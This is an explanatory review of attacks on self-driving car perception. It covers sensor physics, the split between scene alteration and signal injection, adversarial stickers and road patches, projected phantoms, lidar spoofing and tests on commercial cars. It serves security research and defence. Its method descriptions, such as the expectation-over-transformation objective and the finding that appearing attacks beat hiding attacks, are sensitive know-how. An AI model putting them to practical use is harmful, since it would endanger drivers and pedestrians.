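# Attacks on self-driving car perception: altering the scene and injecting false sensor signals

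## How a self-driving car perceives the road

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a model of its surroundings, which its computers rebuild many times a second from sensor readings. Most of those readings come from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and radar (which uses radio waves). If the model is wrong, the car may brake unnecessarily or hit something, even when every component is working. Since the mid-2010s, security researchers have shown that outsiders can deliberately cause these errors by altering the scene in front of the car or sending false signals into its sensors.

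Altering the scene and injecting false sensor signals both exploit the way perception normally works. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), divide the usual design into perception, planning and control, and point out that each module treats the previous one's output as correct. The perception stack comes first and runs from the sensor hardware through detection, fusion and tracking to the list of objects the car plans around.

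If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the car will reach her in a little over two seconds. It has to add her to its list of detected objects well before then.

### Light: the camera

A camera is a passive sensor, which means it emits nothing and only collects light that the sun, street lamps and headlights cast on the scene. The lens focuses light from the pedestrian's coat onto an image sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells called pixels. Each pixel converts the light that reaches it into a number.

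By similar triangles, a pedestrian's height in the image is fH/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, H is her real height and Z is her distance from the camera. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres fills about 113 rows, and so does a child half that height at 15 metres. A single image shows direction well, but software has to infer distance from the usual sizes of objects, from the spot where the feet meet the road, or from other cameras and earlier frames.

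Most car cameras also use a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, so the bottom row records the scene some milliseconds after the top one. Fast-moving objects therefore appear slanted, and a rapidly flickering lamp leaves light and dark bands because some rows gather light while it is on and others while it is off.

The raw numbers then go through an image signal processor. Each pixel normally sits behind a filter that passes one colour, so the processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It also suppresses noise, corrects the colour balance and compresses the range between deep shadow and glare. Automatic exposure control uses the brightness of one frame to set the exposure for the next, so a strong light in one corner can darken the rest of the image. The software that detects pedestrians works on this processed image.

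### A laser pulse: the lidar

Lidar is an active sensor, meaning that it sends out its own energy and measures what comes back. The most common type times how long a short infrared pulse takes to reach a target and return. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. If the echo from the pedestrian arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres, and she is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond would change the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

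The direction of each point comes from the lidar's record of where it aimed the pulse. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, explains that the sensor sweeps pulses across horizontal and vertical angles to build a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points from one scan. More distant objects get fewer points. A lidar that fires every 0.2 degrees horizontally and vertically puts roughly 80 points on an adult at 30 metres and about 20 at 60 metres.

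The laser echo is faint, and sunlight also reaches the detector. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, models a receiver that registers an echo whenever the signal crosses a threshold set at five times the typical fluctuation of the background. In this model, the laser pulse causes 99.977% of detections, assuming the weakest pulse the sensor can still detect and a listening window long enough for echoes from 600 metres.

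That figure is reassuring about sunlight, which fluctuates at random, but it does not cover a pulse from another laser, which can cross the same threshold as a real echo can. Guo lists interference from other devices as a weakness of pulsed lidar. A less common type of lidar transmits a continuous beam of steadily changing frequency and compares the returning light with the outgoing light. According to Guo, background light and other devices' non-coherent light (light with no fixed phase relation to the sensor's own beam) do not affect this type.

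### A radio wave: the radar

Car radar mostly works on that second principle, using radio waves about four millimetres long. Iovescu and Rao (2020) describe the steps in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, a Texas Instruments introduction. The radar transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises at a constant rate. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer combines the two signals and outputs a signal at the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency.

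For the pedestrian, the delay is again 200 nanoseconds. If the transmitted frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, it rises 6 megahertz during that delay, and the mixer produces a 6-megahertz tone. In general, this beat frequency is 2RS/c, where R is the range and S is the rate at which the transmitted frequency rises. A parked van farther away produces a higher tone, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, separates the two. The tones merge if the objects' ranges differ by less than c/2B, where B is the total span of frequencies in the chirp. For a span of 4 gigahertz, that limit is 3.75 centimetres.

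The radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of successive chirps. *Why Learn What Physics Already Knows?* (2026), a paper on radar sensing of human posture, gives the phase shift between two chirps as 4πvT/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar, T the time between chirps and λ the wavelength. Our car approaches the pedestrian at about 14 metres per second, so it moves about half a millimetre in the 40 microseconds between chirps. This shifts the phase by about 100 degrees, which is easy to measure. Her walking speed across the road hardly affects the measurement, because she is moving sideways to the beam.

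The radar finds an object's direction by comparing the phase of the echo at several antennas. Modern "4D" units do this horizontally and vertically, and *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) traces the limits of their angular measurement to the antenna spacing. Khan and colleagues rate radar's angular resolution below that of cameras and lidar, though radar keeps working in fog and rain.

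### From readings to a detection

A detector then identifies objects, such as pedestrians, in the image, point cloud and radar returns. It is usually a neural network, a program whose millions of internal values come from training on labelled examples. For each object it finds, a camera detector outputs a box in the image, a label and a confidence score. A lidar detector outputs three-dimensional boxes. The software discards boxes whose scores fall below a set threshold, so an attacker can make the car miss a pedestrian by lowering her score below that threshold, without erasing her from the image.

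Small computed changes to an input can make a network err. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The changes work partly because many small effects can add up. A slight change to an image shifts the network's score by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times the score's sensitivity to that value. Under random noise, some of these terms are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose the direction of each change so that all the terms add up. Across 100,000 equally sensitive values, the computed change moves the score about 300 times as far as random noise of the same strength, and a person may not notice either. Networks are also vulnerable because they learn any pattern that helped separate pedestrians from background in the training images, including textures that mean nothing to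 people, and an attacker can print such a texture. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern computed to make a network err. It changes only a limited area of the image but can change that area drastically.

A white-box attacker knows the network's internal values and can use them to compute the sensitivities directly. A black-box attacker doesn't know them, but can either query the system repeatedly and watch how the output changes, or compute an example against a substitute model and hope it also fools the target. This second approach relies on transfer, which often works because networks with similar training data come to depend on similar patterns. Transfer becomes less reliable as the models become less alike, so success against a freely available detector is weak evidence about a commercial car whose network no outsider has examined. The same terms apply to sensors. For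 example, someone who knows how a particular lidar schedules its pulses has white-box knowledge of that lidar.

### Fusion, tracking and the plan

Sensor fusion combines the data or detections of several sensors into one estimate. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main strategies. In early fusion, the software combines low-level data before any detector has produced a result. It might project the lidar points onto the camera image, extract features from both and feed them together to one network. The network can then learn from combinations, such as a human outline in the image backed by lidar points. Early fusion requires heavy computation and very exact knowledge of the sensors' relative positions and orientations.

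In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the results. It projects the lidar's box for the pedestrian onto the image, then divides the area where it overlaps the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, score 0.6. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software treats the boxes as one object and can take the label from the camera and the distance from the lidar. Late fusion is easier to build and inspect, but it needs a rule for when one sensor detects a pedestrian and the other does not. That rule is especially important when someone is interfering with one of the sensors.

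The tracker then links detections from frame to frame into objects, each with a position and speed. It predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to these predictions and corrects its estimates. In the widely used Kalman filter, the new estimate is the prediction plus a fraction of the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The fraction is larger when the measurement is more reliable. For example, the tracker predicts that the pedestrian will be 28.6 metres away a tenth of a second after the first reading. If the lidar measures 29.0 metres and the fraction is one half, the new estimate is 28.8 metres.

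Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm a new object, and keep a confirmed one alive for a few frames after it disappears. A one-frame glitch therefore seldom gets through. But because trackers tolerate gaps, they can also turn a false detection that succeeds only in some frames into a continuous object. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how sensor attacks spread through a vehicle's software, includes this effect in its model. A prediction module then extrapolates each object's path over the next few seconds, and any error in the object's position carries into the predicted path. The planner then chooses a path and speed, and the car brakes for the pedestrian.

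Real systems are less neatly divided. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a single learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time and outputs objects along with richer internal data. This is closer to early fusion than to late fusion. A slower vision-language model, which relates images to general knowledge, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Another network predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. Zhang and colleagues leave such foundation-model stacks out of their survey and assume the older modular design, so their conclusions about how errors spread may not fully apply to a car like Waymo's.

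### What current cars carry

Waymo's newest system, the sixth generation, combines cameras, lidar and imaging radar with microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo (2024) presented the design with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo (2026) adds that the system has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation, and that they use a 17-megapixel sensor. The first vehicle with this system is a van-like robotaxi called the Ojai, and Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced its first public riders in May.

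According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company combines sensors because lidar provides geometry, cameras provide meaning (the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light) and radar provides speed, even through fog or dust. Its cars also use a detailed stored map. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi maker, also combines cameras, radars and lidars, according to its vehicle brochure (2025).

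Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras. It once fitted radar as well, but version 9 of its "Full Self-Driving" software stopped using it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. The *Cameras* section of Tesla's Model Y manual lists eight exterior cameras: two behind the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front wing, one at the front bumper and one above the rear number plate. In privately owned cars, these cameras support driver assistance, and the driver remains responsible. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) covers a Model Y that drives with nobody in the driver's seat, using "a camera suite and sound detection technology". An attacker has no lidar or radar to spoof on such a car, but the car also has no direct measurement of distance with which to check what its networks infer from the images.

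## Two routes to a false perception, and how to tell them apart

An outsider can try to make a car misjudge the pedestrian ahead by altering the environment or by injecting a signal into the car's sensor. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first an indirect attack and the second a direct attack, and makes this the basic division among attacks on perception. Its examples of indirect attacks include road markings that mislead lane detection, patterns projected onto signs and walls, specially designed objects, and clothes that hide the wearer from a detector. Its examples of direct attacks include laser pulses that add objects to a lidar's point cloud or remove them, and sound or electromagnetic interference that disturbs a camera.

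An indirect attack changes the scene, so a correctly working sensor records something misleading. A direct attack sends energy into the sensor, so its measurement no longer matches the scene. Either type of attack can cause either of two errors. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. Lidar papers often call these "removal" and "injection".

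### Where each attack enters

We can describe perception as a chain of five links: scene, physical signal, sensor, data and model. In our example, the scene is the pedestrian and the street around her. The physical signal is the light or echo that travels from her to the car. The data are the sensor's readings as they pass through the car's software, and the model is everything that interprets them, from the detector to the tracker.

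An indirect attack changes the scene that the sensors observe. For example, an attacker might print an adversarial patch on a pedestrian's coat. The camera records the right colours in the right place and the software delivers the image unaltered, so only the model fails. Sometimes the model works correctly too. Khan and colleagues' survey includes cardboard cut-outs that create phantom obstacles, and a good cut-out of a pedestrian might also make a human driver brake.

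A direct attack leaves the scene unchanged. If someone fires laser pulses at a lidar, the attack enters at the physical signal, where false pulses mix with real echoes. The lidar times the false pulses accurately, but its design relies on the false assumption that every pulse it receives is an echo of one it sent. Electromagnetic interference enters one step later, in the sensor's own electronics, where it induces voltages that make the readings no longer match the light. In both cases the model may work as its designers intended, because "car" is the correct output for a point cloud that contains a convincing car.

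The route an attack takes affects where a defence can work. Curran and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked examples, as a leading defence against altered scenes, though it somewhat reduces performance in normal conditions. Such training can do little about a point cloud that looks genuine in every respect. Defences against direct attacks may need changes to the sensor hardware, and Curran and colleagues consider them harder to build because the attacker is usually better equipped. Some attacks exploit two links at once. For example, an attacker who can inject only a few lidar points can place them where they exploit a weakness in the detector.

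Attackers can also reach the data and the model without going through a sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) studies Trojans, malicious code that secretly alters a sensor's output after the sensor takes a measurement. Curran and colleagues describe work of this kind on Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, in which changing the sensor data in real time led to emergency braking or collisions. Replaying recorded data was enough to cause serious accidents.

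An attacker who reaches the model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that the network applies when a particular trigger appears. In one lane-detection attack in Khan and colleagues' survey, the trigger is an ordinary traffic cone. The cone is part of the scene, but it works as a trigger only because the attacker tampered with the training data. Trojans and backdoors both require access to the car's software, its suppliers or its training data. An attacker at the roadside has no such access, so neither attack belongs to the two routes.

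### Other ways to sort the attacks

Other surveys draw their lines elsewhere, mostly because they were written for different purposes.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, look only at the sensor and its wiring. An out-of-band signal is one that the sensor was never meant to measure, such as a sound that shakes part of a camera. The attack exploits hardware imperfections that let this signal affect the reading. They locate the weakness in the step that converts a physical quantity into an analogue electrical one, and they argue that nothing can authenticate this step. Light from a pedestrian's coat can't carry a cryptographic signature that proves its source, as a digital message can. A signature added after the conversion would prove which sensor produced a reading, but not that the reading was true. Lidar and radar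 can partly avoid this problem by marking their outgoing signals and looking for the mark in the echo, but a camera can't do this because it is passive and sends out no signal.

This scheme is most useful to hardware designers, because direct attacks can call for different defences. A filter or shield can block an attack that uses a signal the sensor doesn't need. A false lidar pulse is harder to keep out because it has the same wavelength as a real echo, so a colour filter that blocked it would also block the echo.

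*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) covers 71 papers on cars, drones and the driverless carts used in factories. It uses "sensor spoofing" for stickers and placed objects as well as for injected signals. In most security writing, spoofing means only sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. The broader usage continues in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which applies the word to ordinary mirrors that mislead a lidar. Xu and colleagues leave out jamming, which swamps a sensor so that it measures nothing useful, because they consider it crude and easy to detect.

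The survey classifies attacks as active or passive, depending on whether the attacker has to be exposed while the attack is going on. A sticker is passive, and a laser aimed at a lidar is active. A projector shining on a road sign also counts as active, although it changes only the scene, so this classification doesn't match the division into direct and indirect attacks. It is a good guide to the attacker's risk of being caught. The survey also puts equipment costs at under $100 for stickers and over $1,000 for lidar lasers and radar spoofers.

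Xu and colleagues also trace false readings through to the vehicle's actions, which lets them look for untried attacks. They list 103 possible attack vectors, 26 of which earlier researchers had carried out. Some of these vectors involve more than one sensor. For instance, false motion readings can make a camera's stabiliser correct for movement that never happened, which blurs the image and causes the detector to mislabel what is in it.

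*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by their consequences. A model-level attack makes a network err, for example by misclassifying an object or taking too long to classify it. A system-level attack manipulates the environment so that the whole vehicle violates a functional or safety requirement. A patch that makes the detector miss a stop sign in a few frames succeeds at the model level, but it succeeds at the system level only if the car then does something it shouldn't, such as driving through the junction without stopping. The search behind the taxonomy returned 9,748 papers, of which the team kept 21 as highly relevant to failures of the whole vehicle. The distinction is useful for judging how dangerous an attack is, but less useful for classifying a laser pulse fired into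 a lidar, which changes nothing in the environment in the ordinary sense.

In the most recent of these surveys, Khan and colleagues (2026) sort 48 studies along seven dimensions, including the sensor attacked, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the place of testing. They distinguish three attack media (patches, three-dimensional objects and signal spoofers), six classes and 20 methods. Their "attack surface" dimension is close to the division used here, because it separates manipulation of physical objects or surroundings from manipulation of the sensor. Sorting the studies this finely makes gaps in the research easy to see. For example, 41 of the 48 studies attack the input to perception, and hardly any connect radar attacks to lane-detection failures. A combination may be missing because it is impossible or because researchers have not tried it yet.

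### Infrared light on a traffic sign

A beam that reflects off the scene into the camera is the hardest case for any of these schemes. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Takami Sato and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs so that the reflected light would mislead sign recognition. A camera sensor can register this light, though people can't see it. The attack adds energy, as a direct attack does, but the energy reaches the camera by bouncing off an object on the street.

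The surveys classify it differently, and sometimes a single survey is inconsistent. Curran and colleagues cite a preliminary version of the work twice, once among patterns projected onto signs, which they call indirect, and once among infrared signals injected into cameras, which they call direct. They also list two studies of physical objects among the laser attacks on lidar. Khan and colleagues classify Sato's attack as physical-world by surface but as signal spoofing by mechanism. They assign it the same method as *GhostImage* (2020), which, according to their own summary, injects phantom objects directly into the camera's pipeline.

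The laser attack is indirect because the camera accurately records what is in front of it. The laser changes how the sign looks in infrared, and light carries the bright pattern from the sign to the camera in the normal way. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes a direct attack, in which the attacker projects light into the camera itself. This attack exploits automatic exposure control and lens flare, which creates ghost images inside the lens. The resulting image contains a false object that corresponds to nothing on the street.

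The threat from the infrared attack depends on the camera. Khan and colleagues note that car cameras normally have filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, just beyond visible red, so an attacker needs far more power to leave a usable pattern in the image. However, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) points out that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better at night. A result on a camera without a filter therefore applies mainly to cars whose cameras also lack one.

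More recent attacks do not need the laser. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested near-infrared patterns on signs from a range of camera positions, including sideways shifts of half a metre to imitate different positions in the lane. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average in almost all of these positions. It worked less well at greater distances from one of the sideways positions, where the light source's reflection became prominent on the sign. The team also drove past an altered sign outdoors, approaching from 30 metres at 10 and 30 kilometres per hour. Most traffic is faster, and a faster car would capture fewer frames of the sign, leaving fewer for the attack to corrupt and fewer for the tracker to average.

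The attack in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses a rapidly rotating infrared display, whose moving lights merge into a stable picture. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it on at a chosen moment, so the display could target a single car, whereas a sticker misleads every susceptible car that passes. The attack is still indirect, because the display is a real object in the scene and the camera records its light correctly.

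### Tape on the sensor

Tape over a sensor's window raises the opposite problem, because it touches the sensor but injects no signal. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker places a particular tape over the lidar or the camera. The attacker needs physical contact but can reach both sensors from outside the car, and owners seldom inspect them.

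The attack is named for a shift in perspective, which would require only a slight bending of light. If a transparent film turned the light by one degree, a pedestrian 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side. A lidar would make the same error as a camera, because it would record the direction in which it aimed its pulse rather than the direction the pulse took after the film bent it. The echo would return along the same bent path, so the measured distance would be almost exactly right. A film that acted as a weak lens would instead change how far away objects appeared to a camera. By the formula fH/Z from the previous section, magnifying the image by 20% would make the same pedestrian appear to be 25 metres away.

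Tape acts on the physical signal in the last few millimetres before the sensor. The scene is unchanged, and the electronics behind the window work normally. Tape fits one of Curran and colleagues' two descriptions of a direct attack, "physically manipulating the sensor", but not the other, injecting a signal. Under the stricter definition, which requires energy to be sent into the sensor, tape belongs to neither route and is better called tampering.

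For a defender, though, it is more like a direct attack. Retraining a detector to resist adversarial patches would not reveal that every object appeared half a metre to the left of its true position. Inspecting the sensor's window or comparing the sensor's data with data from another sensor that has no tape on it might reveal the error.

### A working test

That comparison suggests a test for any attack in the field. The test is whether a second, untouched sensor of the same kind, right beside the first, would record the same false thing. If it would, the deception is in the scene and the attack is indirect. If only the first sensor would be wrong, the attack is at the sensor. Such an attack is direct if the attacker sends energy into the sensor, and tampering if not.

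An altered scene would usually fool a second sensor too, while a false signal aimed at the first sensor usually would not. A second camera would photograph the same patch on a coat or infrared pattern on a sign, and the same mirror would mislead a second lidar. But a second lidar that fires its pulses on a different schedule would not reproduce a phantom car made from pulses timed to match the first one. A second camera would see a lens-flare ghost in a different place or not at all, because the ghost forms inside the lens.

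The test becomes arbitrary in at least three places. One is what counts as "the same kind". If the second camera has an infrared filter and the first does not, the second records a clean sign, and the attack appears to be at the sensor. The comparison therefore has to use a sensor that responds to the same wavelengths.

Dazzling light is also hard to classify. A powerful lamp beside the road would blind both cameras, as the low sun does, so it would count as indirect under the test. Curran and colleagues count attempts to obscure the surroundings as direct when they work by manipulating the sensor, and jamming by light normally goes in that category. This is only a convention, but a reasonable one, since the aim is to stop the sensor from measuring.

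The third problem arises with devices that respond to any radar signal they receive. A transmitter that sent back a delayed copy of each signal could fool both radars, so the test would again indicate an altered scene. This is a direct attack by definition, because the device transmits its own energy. A passive reflective tag that misled the same radars would be an indirect attack. The car's radar might receive similar echoes from the transmitter and the tag, and the classification would depend on whether the device had a power supply.

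An attacker can still use both routes together. It is then most useful to identify the first link that produces a false output, because earlier links have no errors to correct.

### The two routes compared

In Xu and colleagues' survey, the attacks on cameras, lidar and radar all work from more than five metres, whichever route they take. However, an object used to alter the scene can stay by the road after the attacker has left, whereas someone injecting a signal generally has to keep equipment within range of a moving car and pointed at it. For an attack on a camera and a lidar at once, Khan and colleagues assume a clear line of sight and a distance of roughly 10 to 100 metres.

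Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while lidar and radar attacks mostly assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge. There are exceptions, including a black-box attack on radar, and the pattern reflects researchers' assumptions as much as what an attacker would need to know. The table lists tape under direct attacks because defences against it start in the same place as defences against those attacks.

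| | Indirect attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The road, a sign, or an object or garment that the car will see; no access to the car | A path for light, sound or radio waves to the sensor; physical contact for tape |
| Distance | Anywhere in the sensor's view; the attacker can be far away | Usually metres to tens of metres, within range of the car throughout; tape needs contact only once |
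| Knowledge | The detector or a similar one for computed patterns; little for a plain decoy | The sensor's timing, frequencies or optics for precise spoofing; less for jamming |
| How long the effect lasts | Until someone removes the object; for projected light, only while it is on | Only while the attacker transmits; for tape, until someone removes it |
| Who else is affected | Other cars with similar sensors and models, and sometimes human drivers | Mainly the targeted sensor, though strong light or radio signals can spill over to others |
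| Traces left | An object that investigators can find, or a pattern in the recorded images | Often nothing on the road; possible anomalies in the raw readings, if the car saved them |
| Earliest point at which a defence can act | Usually the model, because the sensor's data are genuine; the sensor, if a filter can block the added light | The sensor, through filters, shielding or checks on its own pulses, before the false reading becomes data |

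## Changing what cameras see: signs, lane markings, projections and patterns

With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 50 pixels at 30 metres and 150 at 10 metres. As the car approaches, the sign also moves towards the edge of the image, turns relative to the camera and may pass in and out of shadow. A sticker on the sign has to mislead the car's software despite these changes. The first adversarial examples couldn't, because researchers computed each one for a single image, and a slight rotation often made it fail. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers therefore dismissed physical attacks as a threat.

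### Computing one pattern for many views

The method that changed this is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the pattern for the whole range of views that the camera might get. Starting from an ordinary object x, a program searches for the altered version x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T.

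Here t is a transformation, one way the object might appear to the camera, such as smaller, rotated or in dim light. T is the distribution of these transformations, which represents the attacker's guess about the conditions during the attack. The network receives the image t(x′), and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability it assigns to y, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over T.

The first term therefore rewards a pattern that produces the wrong label across many views. The second term keeps the pattern inconspicuous by penalizing d, which measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same transformation. λ sets the weight of that penalty. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker would replace the first term with one that rewards a low score for that object.

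Because the program averages the logarithms of the probabilities, a single view in which a pattern fails badly greatly lowers the pattern's score. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% in three views out of four and 1% in the last, while another gives it 60% in all four. The first has the higher average probability, about 75%, but its average logarithm is −1.16, against −0.51 for the second, so the program chooses the second.

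A program cannot average over infinitely many views, so it draws a batch of random transformations, works out how each part of the pattern should change to raise the average, makes a small change and repeats with a new batch. Athalye and colleagues did this for 1,000 flat images, and a classifier gave the altered images the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views. They also printed a three-dimensional turtle whose colouring made a classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A printed baseball designed to be labelled an espresso got that label in 59 of 100.

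An attack that must work across a wider range of views generally has to change the object more. The average covers only the conditions that the attacker included in T, so a pattern computed for daylight may fail at night.

### Stop signs, road patches and phantoms

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that make an image classifier misread real road signs. They suspected that simulated transformations would miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the pattern to the surface of the sign and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti. On a stop sign, they made the classifier give the intended wrong label in every laboratory image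 and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

These figures are for a classifier, which receives an image already cropped to the sign and only has to name it. A car's detector also has to find the sign in the full scene, and other researchers had reported at the time that printed signs did not fool detectors. Eykholt's group later extended its method to a detector.

Road markings pose a different problem because the car's response changes what the camera records next. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. They computed dirt-like patterns for adhesive patches like those road crews use for repairs. The patches left the real lane lines intact but made the software's estimate of them bend to one side.

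One misread frame has almost no effect on such a system. The study used software from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that limits how quickly the steering can change. An error can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which at 72 kilometres per hour moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. The car has to drift 73.5 centimetres to leave a highway lane. Each steering error also moves the camera, so the next image shows a slightly different stretch of road. Averaging over independent random views doesn't capture this dependence. Sato and colleagues therefore added a model of the car's motion to predict what the camera would record after each wrong steering decision, and computed the patch for the whole sequence of frames.

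In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patch pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, in 0.903 seconds or less on average. An average driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. In real-car tests, the team fed a trace of the attack into the vehicle, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials despite its automatic emergency braking. These trials tested the consequences of the steering error rather than the camera's view of a patch on the road. The attacker had full white-box knowledge of the software.

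A projected phantom is a picture of a person, a car or a sign. It needs no computed pattern, because the detector correctly identifies what the picture shows. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware and the Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance unit. Both products treated flat images shown for only a few milliseconds as real objects. When the team hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, Tesla's Autopilot stopped suddenly. An earlier version, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), reports that phantoms also made a car steer into the oncoming lane.

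The phantoms worked on commercial products, but most attacks with stickers and posters had succeeded only on research models. Until 2024, researchers largely did not know whether these attacks would also work on cars that people can buy.

### The test on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four popular car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, which gave the team five functions to attack. The team selected the three published hiding attacks that had transferred between detection models in physical tests, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. Computing each attack against two freely available detectors produced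 six patterns, and therefore 30 combinations of pattern and function.

The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine, at 8 kilometres per hour, with three runs for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to act on it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The two successful patterns worked in all three runs, both against stop-sign recognition on the same car. The other four patterns never worked against that function, and none of the six worked against the car's speed-limit recognition.

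The published transfer rates poorly predicted how the attacks performed on the cars. Eykholt's attack had the lowest rate of the three, 18.9%, yet one version of it worked every time on the vulnerable function. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

Three runs are too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that usually does. The sample of cars is also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But this figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested just one model from each of four of those brands. Still, 28 complete failures are hard to reconcile with the earlier belief that a sticker computed on one network would fool most others.

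### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and position as soon as they detect it, and keep both until the car has passed that place. They call this spatial memorisation. In their tests, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. All three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after its last detection.

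Spatial memorisation makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A single detection puts a sign in memory, so an attacker hiding a real sign has to prevent every detection during the approach, while one false detection is enough to make a fake sign appear. If an attack works with probability p on each of n independent sightings, a hiding attack succeeds with probability pⁿ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10, hiding succeeds about 35% of the time, while appearing is practically certain to succeed.

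Ten sightings is a realistic number. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres to a sign in about 2.2 seconds, which allows ten sightings if it needs 0.22 seconds to detect and store the sign. At the 8 kilometres per hour of the car-park test, it would get about 60 sightings, and an attack that hides the sign in 90% of sightings would hide it in all 60 only about 0.2% of the time. The low speed, which the team chose for safety, may therefore have made the attacks less successful.

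Earlier papers usually averaged the success rate over all frames, which conceals this difference. If an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, the average is 50%, but a hiding attack would fail every time and an appearing attack would succeed every time. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the success rate separately for each distance range and combined the rates according to the same logic. The number of sightings in their calculation depends on the car's speed and the time it needs to store a sign.

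On this measure, the score for Eykholt's printed attack on research models fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had white-box knowledge. The strongest of the three printed attacks fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. That attack was a hiding attack, which also had an appearing version. The hiding version scored higher on the old measure, but the appearing version scored much higher on the new one, reaching 87.6% with white-box knowledge and 64.2% on unfamiliar models.

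The formulas assume that sightings are independent, but successive frames show nearly the same view of a sign, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the pattern always worked in either all ten sightings or none, hiding and appearing would both succeed 90% of the time. Real approaches to a sign fall somewhere between full independence and this case, so 35% is a low estimate of an attacker's chance of hiding a sign.

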